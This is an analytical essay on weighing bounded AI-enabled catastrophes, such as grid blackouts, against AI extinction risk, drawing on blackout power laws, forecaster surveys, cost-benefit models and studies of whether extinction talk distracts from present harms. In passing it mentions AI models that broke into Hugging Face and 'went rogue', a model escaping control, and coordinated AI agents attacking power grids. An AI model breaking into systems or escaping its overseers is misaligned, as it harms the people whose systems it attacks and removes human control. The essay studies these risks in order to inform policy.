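Blackouts follow this pattern fairly well. In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) fitted the formula to American blackouts from 2002 to 2018. Of 1,341 blackouts, 448 affected at least about 140,000 customers, and above that size the researchers estimated α at 1.31, with a standard error of 0.08. At that value, blackouts affecting more than 14 million customers make up 0.24% of these large blackouts but 24% of the customers expected to lose power in them. The formula predicts only about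 one blackout that big among the 448, so there is little data on the events behind almost a quarter of the estimated loss. That share would be 35% if α were 1.23 and 17% if it were 1.39.

Older studies found even heavier tails. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, by Weron and Simonsen, analyzes North American blackouts from 1984 to 2002, measured by lost power instead of customers, and finds an α of about 1. At exactly 1, every tenfold range of sizes does the same total damage, so blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 megawatts do as much as those of 100 to 1,000. The average is then infinite, because the formula sets no maximum size. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, by Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023), lists results from several countries that correspond to an α between about 0.3 and 1. Nesti and colleagues argue that values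 below 1 come from fitting small and large blackouts together, and that methods focused on the largest ones give a finite average.

A blackout cannot be larger than the grid. The United States has roughly 160 million electricity customers. If α is 1.31, a limit of that size only lowers the average large blackout from about 590,000 customers to 540,000. If α is below 1, the average depends mostly on the limit. At 0.6, for example, raising the largest possible blackout from 1,000 to 10,000 times the minimum multiplies the average by 2.6, whereas at 1.31 it adds only 5%. In the simulated grids of *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020), the power law stops holding for the largest blackouts, and it covers a wider range of sizes as the grid grows. Connecting grids may therefore make the worst case larger, even though neighbours can help each other restart,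 as France and Morocco helped Spain.

The loss from a blackout depends on how long it lasts as well as how many customers it affects. Nesti and colleagues cite evidence that very long blackouts are much rarer, relative to ordinary ones, than very widespread ones. They attribute the heavy tail in blackout size to city sizes, which follow a power law with nearly the same exponent. When lines fail and the grid splits, the shortage is roughly proportional to the size of the largest city in the part that is short of power. If they are right, upgrading the grid would make large blackouts somewhat rarer without changing α. They suggest that local generators and storage, which help people cope during a blackout, may be a better investment.

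Blackouts caused by attacks could follow a different pattern from those in the records, which were mostly caused by storms, faults and human error. A cascading failure in North America usually stops at the boundary between its separate grids, but a coordinated group of AI agents could attack two grids at once. The historical α is therefore weak evidence about such attacks, though it is good evidence about ordinary blackouts.

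If such a curve is extended all the way to extinction, extinction adds little to the expected loss. Suppose the disaster with a 10% probability kills at least 1,000 people, and the number of deaths follows a power law with an α of 1.2. The expected loss is then about 580 deaths, compared with 100 if the disaster kills exactly 1,000 people. Extinction contributes only about four of the 580, because its probability is 1 in 2 billion. The case that extinction dominates the expected loss therefore depends on a cause that the history of disasters can't reveal, mainly that people might lose control of AI. There are only forecasts of how likely that is.

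### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have given very different answers about AI disasters, partly because researchers asked them about different things.

The most recent figures come from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The panel's survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered both kinds of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the panel works. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers.

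The main sources on extinction itself are older. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022, and its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 11 forecasters worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Another is a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which the economist Charles Jones cites in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

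| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, superforecasters and the public | May–June 2026 | An AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62%, 70% and 35% |
| 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | A catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks by 2030 | 21% |
| Experts | May–June 2026 | An AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
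| AI experts and superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% and 0.4% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of human control | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Worried forecasters and sceptics | April–May 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% and 0.12% |

These are medians, except for the 21%, which is an average.

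The thresholds for bounded disasters vary enormously. One plane crash could kill 50 people, so the 62% is not a forecast of anything like a national blackout. Saeri and colleagues set the bar at a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or comparable intangible harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The first two are not equivalent, since a million deaths valued at $10 million each would be a $10 trillion loss. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, the same top category ran from the collapse of a continent's infrastructure to a threat to humanity's existence, so the 21% mixes bounded catastrophes with extinction. The experts also gave a 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information, but that category covers AI that misleads people inadvertently, so the figure is not a forecast of election interference.

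The two expert panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. The 2026 panel gave a one-in-four chance that a major harm event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of such an event gives roughly a 15% chance of an event of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion from any use of AI by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher probability to weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their death threshold was much higher and the period was shorter. Counting intangible harm may explain some of the gap. Experts also rated the risks in their own fields, and people who study a danger may overrate it. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as a summary of beliefs, not as verified frequencies.

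Experts disagree even more about extinction. In 2023, the worried group's median forecast was more than 160 times the sceptics', even after the two sides had spent weeks discussing their reasons. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all their questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Superforecasters come closest to the critics' view. They were slightly more likely than experts to expect a modest AI disaster in 2026, but in 2022 they thought extinction far less likely than AI experts did. Their 2022 forecasts may be out of date, because AI has advanced enormously since then.

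In the same tournament, AI experts gave a 12% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, including a 3% chance of extinction. Extinction then accounts for 246 million expected deaths, and the other 9% for at least 74 million. Superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%, which imply 31 million expected deaths from extinction and at least 14 million from the other catastrophes. Very large bounded catastrophes would therefore account for about a quarter of the expected deaths by the experts' numbers and nearly a third by the superforecasters', and probably more, because many would kill well over a tenth of humanity.

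Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is far above the break-even chance. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, it comes to about 1 in 6,000 per decade, more than 10,000 times the 1 in 80 million at which the expected loss from extinction equals that from the first disaster. The question also covered outcomes short of extinction, but even if extinction made up only a hundredth of the 0.12%, its chance would still be about 100 times the break-even level.

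### Distrust of the extinction estimates

A critic may reply that these numbers are meaningless. Humanity has never died out, so there is no past frequency to base an estimate on, and a forecaster who is wrong about 2100 will probably never find out. Accounts of how AI could kill everyone also usually require several things to happen in turn, and people who find each step plausible tend to overestimate the chance that all of them happen. If each of five steps has a 50% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%.

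A past frequency of zero doesn't make the probability zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events with little or no history, estimates the chance that something happens next time as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is how often it has happened in n trials. With no extinctions in 100 centuries, that gives 1/102, or about 1% for the next century. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat this as a naive upper bound for natural extinction. The estimate assumes that the next century will resemble the last hundred, and highly capable AI is the kind of change that would make that assumption false.

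Forecasters have a track record on AI progress, though not on extinction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, and experts gave 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

This record offers sceptics little support, because forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. That doesn't show that they also underestimate the danger, since someone could misjudge how soon AI advances and still be right that it won't kill everyone. But errors about speed do contribute to errors about risk. In the 2026 survey, experts gave a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 a probability five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress.

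The philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley concede in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey were implausibly sensitive to small changes in the wording of questions. A policy that is justified only if the true figure is 5% rather than 1% therefore has a weak basis.

Distrusting the experts is not enough to bring one's estimate of the risk down to the break-even level of 1 in 80 million. Someone who believes there is a 90% chance that the experts' 3% estimate is worthless and the real risk is zero should still put the risk at 0.3%. To reach the break-even level, a critic would have to be extraordinarily confident that extinction won't happen, and would need better evidence than the experts have.

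The philosopher Huw Price makes a similar point about imprecise probabilities in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), using the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA managers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. NASA had no large trials to settle the question, but it still had to decide whether to launch, and rejecting the engineers' estimate as too uncertain amounted to accepting the managers' estimate.

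### Letting tiny probabilities decide

Some critics accept that the risk isn't zero but refuse to let a minute chance of a vast loss determine policy. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use secret powers to kill a trillion people if you refuse. If the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is one in a billion, refusing has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths, so someone who strictly minimizes expected loss would hand over the wallet. If you find the threat even less likely, the stranger can threaten to kill more people.

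The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in analyzing climate change. His Dismal Theorem shows that if extreme losses are common enough and people are averse enough to losing everything, the expected loss can become infinite. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then sets no limit on how much to spend on prevention. In *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk of total destruction?*, Bailey explains the objection of another economist, William Nordhaus, that Weitzman's assumptions imply societies would pay unlimited amounts to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, which they plainly don't. If we count only people alive today, the expected loss is finite, because the worst loss is $82 quadrillion. The largest possible loss still has an enormous influence on the expected loss, much as the size of the grid does when α is below 1.

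Price argues that people should investigate grave risks even when they seem unlikely. The more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that opposed talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Price puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to set the risk aside, because wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it.

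Price uses commercial aviation's accident rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. About three serious accidents a year among 100,000 flights a day come to roughly 1 per 10 million flights. But one "flight" of AI could be a new model, a year or a century, and each gives a very different standard. The principle also covers only when to take a risk seriously, not how to respond. For example, a cheap investigation may be justified at odds that wouldn't justify shutting down an industry.

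Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry but denies that it applies to AI, because the probabilities people have offered are far from tiny. He is right about most of the estimates in the table, since few people would ignore a 3% chance of death, or even a 0.4% chance. But the objection does defeat the weaker argument that extinction must take priority because its risk surely exceeds 1 in 80 million. Nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 80 million from one of 1 in 8 billion, so a policy that depends on the difference has no real support.

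### What the next dollar achieves

A large expected loss is a poor guide to spending if money can't reduce it. The relevant figure is the marginal return, the harm that the next unit of money or effort prevents. Suppose $1 billion spent on spare transformers and backup power would cut the expected loss from the $110 billion disaster by a fifth, or $2.2 billion. If extinction has a 0.1% chance over the decade, its expected loss is $82 trillion. Spending $1 billion on preventing extinction would then have the same benefit if it removed about 1/37,000 of the risk.

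Nobody could verify such a small reduction in extinction risk, even if it looks easy to achieve. An engineer can test whether a generator starts, but no experiment can detect a change from 0.1% to 0.099997%. The work might even increase the risk. Critch and Krueger warn that a safety technique that works on today's AI but fails on more powerful systems could create a false sense of security. The difficulty of verifying progress is a better argument for working on bounded harms than distrust of the extinction estimates, because it holds even if those estimates are right.

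Shulman and Thornley reply that governments can justify large spending on global catastrophes with the cost-benefit analysis they already use for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, which includes some disasters short of extinction. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant.

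They then consider a ten-year programme for the United States against all three dangers, costing less than $400 billion, and assume that it reduces the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Among 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
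- At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, leaves $646 billion.

The programme passes the cost-benefit test even without counting benefits to foreigners, and about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today. The weakest step is the assumption that it would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley call this a low bar that seems plausible to them, but they don't derive it from evidence about the programme's effects. The programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so there is little room for error.

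Most of the programme's money is for pandemics. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion of about $320 billion in itemised costs. By the same valuation, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000. AI work therefore needs a smaller risk reduction to justify its cost than the programme as a whole does, though there is less evidence of what works for AI.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the argument from future generations. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often claim that preventing future people from existing would be an overwhelming moral loss. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots". A government that accepted it would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and might build sealed underground colonies to repopulate the earth, which voters would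 not accept. They claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve nearly as much safety at a price people would accept.

Jones reaches an even larger figure with an economic model that also ignores future generations. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an American, more than a year's output per person. In the baseline version, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction ten years from now. Spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

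Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, or about $2.4 trillion a year for the United States. It was at least 1% of output in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

The cases where the best spending is zero matter most for the dispute with the critics. In Jones's model, this happens when the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. By his approximation, the first dollar prevents about $3 in the baseline case. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, it prevents only 30 cents, and the best spending falls to zero. Yet a 0.1% chance of extinction has an expected loss more than 7,000 times that of the $110 billion disaster. A person can therefore agree that extinction is by far the larger expected loss and still think that spending to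 prevent it is a poor use of money.

That result depends heavily on how much the first few billion dollars reduce the risk, and Jones's assumption about this is a guess. If it takes a whole year's output to remove half of the removable risk, small sums achieve very little. But a few good ideas about controlling AI might achieve far more per dollar, and then some spending would be worthwhile even at a much lower risk. Experts who disagree about whether to spend more on preventing extinction may disagree as much about how effective the spending would be as about how likely extinction is.

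Preventing bounded harms can pass the same test even if extinction has the larger expected loss. Shulman and Thornley note that their measures against pandemics would be worth the money even if they only prevented outbreaks like Covid-19, which cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate. Cutting the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the calculation doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Past records can also be used to estimate the costs of blackouts and fraud, but they are least informative about the rare cases that matter most.

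## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms

A critic can accept that extinction has the larger expected loss and still want people to talk about it less. Even true warnings about extinction do harm if they take attention from problems that need it. Several writers renewed this charge of crowding out in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's posts of September 2026. They explain the harm in different ways, and each explanation needs different evidence.

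### How extinction talk could do harm

In the oldest account, published in *Noema* in 2023, Richards and colleagues argued that people and institutions can attend to only so much at once. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so public discussion tends to converge on one subject. Other harms can then lose attention even if nobody dismisses them.

Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for the focus on extinction. Journalists rarely asked about the basis for Coxon's claims, Ball writes, because they assumed that the people who build AI must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a chance of extinction above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable", the interviewer replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball would rather challenge the framing than argue about the number.

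Extreme claims may also discredit moderate ones. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), the philosopher Kasirzadeh argues that talk of a superintelligence wiping out humanity can make practical lawmakers wary of anything that sounds like science fiction, and can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations. A legislator who finds rogue superintelligence absurd might then reject a proposal to test the software in power stations, because both carry the label "AI safety". Kasirzadeh still considers existential risk a legitimate research topic, but not the only or most urgent reason for AI policy.

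Other critics think the warnings help to sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising. Serazio reasons that a company hoping for a trillion-dollar valuation has to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and that a technology capable of ending civilisation can presumably also do everyday tasks such as answering emails. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, goes further, arguing that a decade of such warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists invest billions more each time. Marcus considers that concentration of power dangerous in itself, although he accepts that many people at these companies believe what they say.

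The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, is more concerned with responsibility. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses technology executives of trying to escape liability under existing laws by marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Moskovitz (2026) quotes a question from her interview with the magazine *WIRED*: "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She points out that when a bridge falls down, people ask who built it so badly, not whether the bridge was ethical.

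Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talking about extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms that everyone already knows about, whether or not the executives believe their own warnings.

### Which harms the critics mean

Few of these critics worry about blackouts or bank runs. In the podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru talks about the environmental damage from data centres, which she thinks are not really necessary. A committee of the British House of Lords comes closer to discussing bounded catastrophes. It called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer security risks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It also thought that catastrophic risks, though less likely,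 could not be ruled out.

| Critic | Harms they consider neglected |
|---|---|
| Gebru | Faulty AI products, environmental damage from data centres |
| Lennard | Data centres, military uses of AI |
| Marcus | Harms that AI already causes, concentration of power in a few companies |
| Kasirzadeh | Failures of systems already in use, and the work of the engineers who fix them |
| House of Lords committee | Cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content, disinformation |

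Only the committee's list overlaps much with the disasters in this comparison. Evidence that talk of extinction had drawn attention away from data centres would therefore do little to show whether it had also drawn attention away from blackouts.

Talk of extinction might even draw attention to blackouts. People who fear a loss of control worry about the same hacking skills that a cyberattack on a power grid would use, and they tend to warn about both. Amodei's botnet warning, for example, drew attention to a bounded catastrophe during a debate about extinction. People who worry about extinction have no similar reason to bring up a data centre's water use or a biased loan decision.

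Even data centres stayed in public view. Lennard finds it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines, and the timing could suit the companies. But if the warnings were a distraction, they do not seem to have worked very well, because by Duran's account midterm voters dealt Silicon Valley "a crushing blow" two months later.

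### Whether fear brings in money

A critic who claims that extinction warnings attract investment has to say what investors would have done without them. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into premises and look for evidence for each. They find no evidence that the warnings caused investment to grow, though they cite a figure that seems to support Marcus: investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, as the warnings multiplied. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and its success could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction.

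Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The group is therefore not neutral, but that doesn't make their point about a common cause wrong.

September 2026 was a better test, because fear rose suddenly and no popular new product came out at the same time that could explain what investors did. On Marcus's account, AI stocks should have risen that month, but Lennard acknowledges that they fell. A few days of falling prices prove little, though, especially as other news was moving the market.

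Investors still bought shares in Anthropic in November, in an offering that valued the company at more than $2 trillion. In Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, the investor Paul Kedrosky compares the mood to the last plane out of Saigon. He says buyers were nervous about AI but saw a last chance to make money before something worse happened. This fits Serazio's cautious version of the argument. The warnings did not deter investors and may have made buying feel more urgent, although many would presumably have bought the shares anyway.

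Ordinary customers seem to get a different message. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and names entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency among their themes. If talk of doom is part of the sales pitch, its main audience is probably investors.

Gebru's argument about liability is harder to test, but it has a stronger example in the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Saying "our models went rogue" draws attention to the models' character, while a court would ask what OpenAI had done to prevent the break-in. Someone can reasonably want OpenAI to pay for the damage and also worry about what a more capable model would do if it escaped the same way.

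On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's posts, President Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed safety standards at the White House. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) describes the standards as voluntary, roughly as Gebru would have predicted. Extinction talk probably did not produce this outcome, since Trump had played down the need for checks on AI at the height of the alarm. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries which wanted to avoid regulation, such as tobacco and energy, have usually minimised the dangers of their products. An executive who says that a product might kill everyone runs a considerable risk of prompting binding rules.

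### Three experiments on individual worry

Researchers have tested the claim about limited attention more directly than the others. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

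Participants in each experiment read five headlines with short opening texts, except for a control group that read nothing. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about AI's immediate risks, and a third only about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

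Participants then rated three things:

- capability, meaning how likely AI is to cause a harm or be capable of causing it;
- likelihood, meaning how probable the harm is within the next ten years;
- impact, meaning how significant the harm would be if it happened.

The first experiment measured capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that its question might mix up likelihood and impact, so the second asked about those two separately, and the third included all three measures.

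The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore corrected the p-values in the last column for the number of tests. A low value means chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

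| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
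| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects of extinction headlines on concern about immediate harms are positive, though only one is clearly different from zero. If the headlines distracted people, the effects should be negative. Someone who learns of a new way AI could be dangerous has no obvious reason to think it safer in other respects, and may well become more suspicious of it in general.

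The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which has a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment did not reproduce this fall. Its uncorrected p-value of 0.45 suggests a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as 0.42 but not a small one. The methods also differed. Participants in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while those in the third rated all of them.

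Participants in the third experiment rated the impact of extinction risks about the same as that of immediate risks such as bias and job losses, which gives some reason to doubt the impact scale. They may have thought of extinction as unreal, or a ten-point scale may be too narrow to show the difference. Either way, these ratings are not estimates of loss. Participants did consider the immediate risks much more likely, and still did after reading about extinction.

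### From worry to headlines and hearings

The experiments cannot detect whether extinction displaces other harms from news coverage or committee hearings. A participant can give ten points to every danger on the list, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story off it, and a committee with time for ten hearings can't hold twenty. The experiments compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, whereas a newspaper that runs five articles on extinction may drop five on fraud. They also measured opinions immediately after a few minutes of reading, among people who had already lived through a year of extinction warnings. The immediate harms that worried participants most were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, so apart from misinformation the results do not concern bounded catastrophes.

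Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

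Evidence about public attention is older and mostly indirect. Swoboda and colleagues draw on a late-2023 analysis of Google searches before and after that spring's extinction warnings. People searched for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and copyright more often afterwards, and for lethal autonomous weapons less often. Interest in researchers and organisations that work on present harms mostly held steady or grew.

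General interest in AI was rising at the time, which could have hidden a distraction effect, so the analysis also included a control for that interest. With this control, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright, but with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The method assumes that no other event affected both kinds of search, which is implausible in a year with so much AI news. None of the searches concerned blackouts, bank fraud or election interference.

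Governments have given more attention to extinction than to other harms at least once. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks were on subjects related to existential risk, and one was on democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits focus more on warming than on local air pollution. That explanation is fair, but time at the summit was limited, and other subjects got less of it.

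There was little sign that extinction had crowded out other topics among researchers. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023 and found that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. About two thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. The true share of work on extinction is probably higher, because much of it appears in blog posts and company reports, which the review left out. Still, the result is evidence against the view that extinction had taken over the field, and one of the two reviewers is a critic of extinction framing.

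Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote one of the first objections to the 2023 extinction statement, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think talk of extinction would distract from other harms, and that he had changed his mind before Hoes and Gilardi published their results. He distinguished the feared effect on individual opinion from the feared effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither had happened. Since the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, he had seen many cases in which people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

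Narayanan's observation does not refute Kasirzadeh's point about credibility. In politics, an opponent can attack the least plausible claim and ignore the rest, and a bill that mentions both rogue superintelligence and grid security gives opponents that opportunity. Here the extreme claim does damage by attracting ridicule, which a survey of people's worries would not measure.

Researchers could settle part of the question by counting newspaper articles about AI-related fraud, grid security and election interference in the weeks before and after 8 September 2026, and comparing the counts with those for the same weeks of 2025. As coverage of Coxon rose, the counts should fall if extinction took space from these subjects, or rise if it brought readers to AI risk in general. The midterm campaign would complicate the figures for election interference, but not those for the power grid.

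### Which message moves people

Even if extinction talk does not crowd out other concerns, it may be a poor way to get the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

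Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. With this method, called maximum difference scaling, people have to choose between messages, so they can't rate them all highly, as participants could in the Zurich experiments. A message's score depends on how often people picked it as most compelling and how often as least compelling.

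Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and, most of all, existential risk. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. Mental health scored poorly because of one unpopular message about an AI therapist, and the other two messages on that theme were neutral.

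Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously and want policies to prevent it, so the result goes against the message their own community has favoured. They offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

The test measured which messages people found compelling, not whether they signed a petition or called a politician. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected that concern with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The most popular theme may therefore not produce the most action. The survey also took place almost a year before Coxon's posts, after which extinction may have felt less remote.

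No message mentioned power cuts, fraud or elections, which is the main limitation for the dispute about bounded catastrophes. Weapons of mass destruction were the closest topic, and their middling score suggests that a large disaster can move people more than extinction does, but less than a threat to their work or their children. A message about a frozen bank account might score higher, because most people can picture it.

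The findings are also evidence against the idea that extinction had taken over public attention. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through 2023, 2024 and most of 2025, despite the famous statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports about people, some of them teenagers, who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. These deaths apparently did more to interest the public in regulation than over two years of warnings about extinction.

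### Whether a first disaster would change minds

If concrete harm moves people more than warnings do, a bounded catastrophe might make them take larger dangers seriously. Hinton raised this possibility in November 2026 when he predicted an AI "Chernobyl". *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hinton considers such a disaster only a matter of time. According to *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (EconoTimes, 2026), he thought a major incident could happen in 2026 or 2027. His examples were an AI-enabled attack that causes a major brownout (a partial loss of power) and an incident that puts the financial system out of action for a week.

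Hinton gave no probability in these reports. Both examples go beyond what any confirmed cyberattack has done to a power grid or payment system.

In the case of Hinton's forecast, the fame of an extinction campaigner brought attention to a bounded catastrophe rather than crowding it out. Hinton signed the extinction statement, and he told Kennedy that there is a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. Yet his warning about grids and banks made headlines as far away as Denmark, where *AI-godfather slår alarm* (Madsen, 2026) began by asking readers to imagine the power suddenly going off. A grid engineer who issued the same warning would probably have had much less coverage.

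Earlier disasters suggest that leaders respond, often quickly, but mainly to the disaster they have just seen. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two treaties, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards. Italians voted against nuclear power the next year, and Italy closed its plants. Governments did not adopt a broader treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and the last reactor at Chernobyl kept running until 2000.

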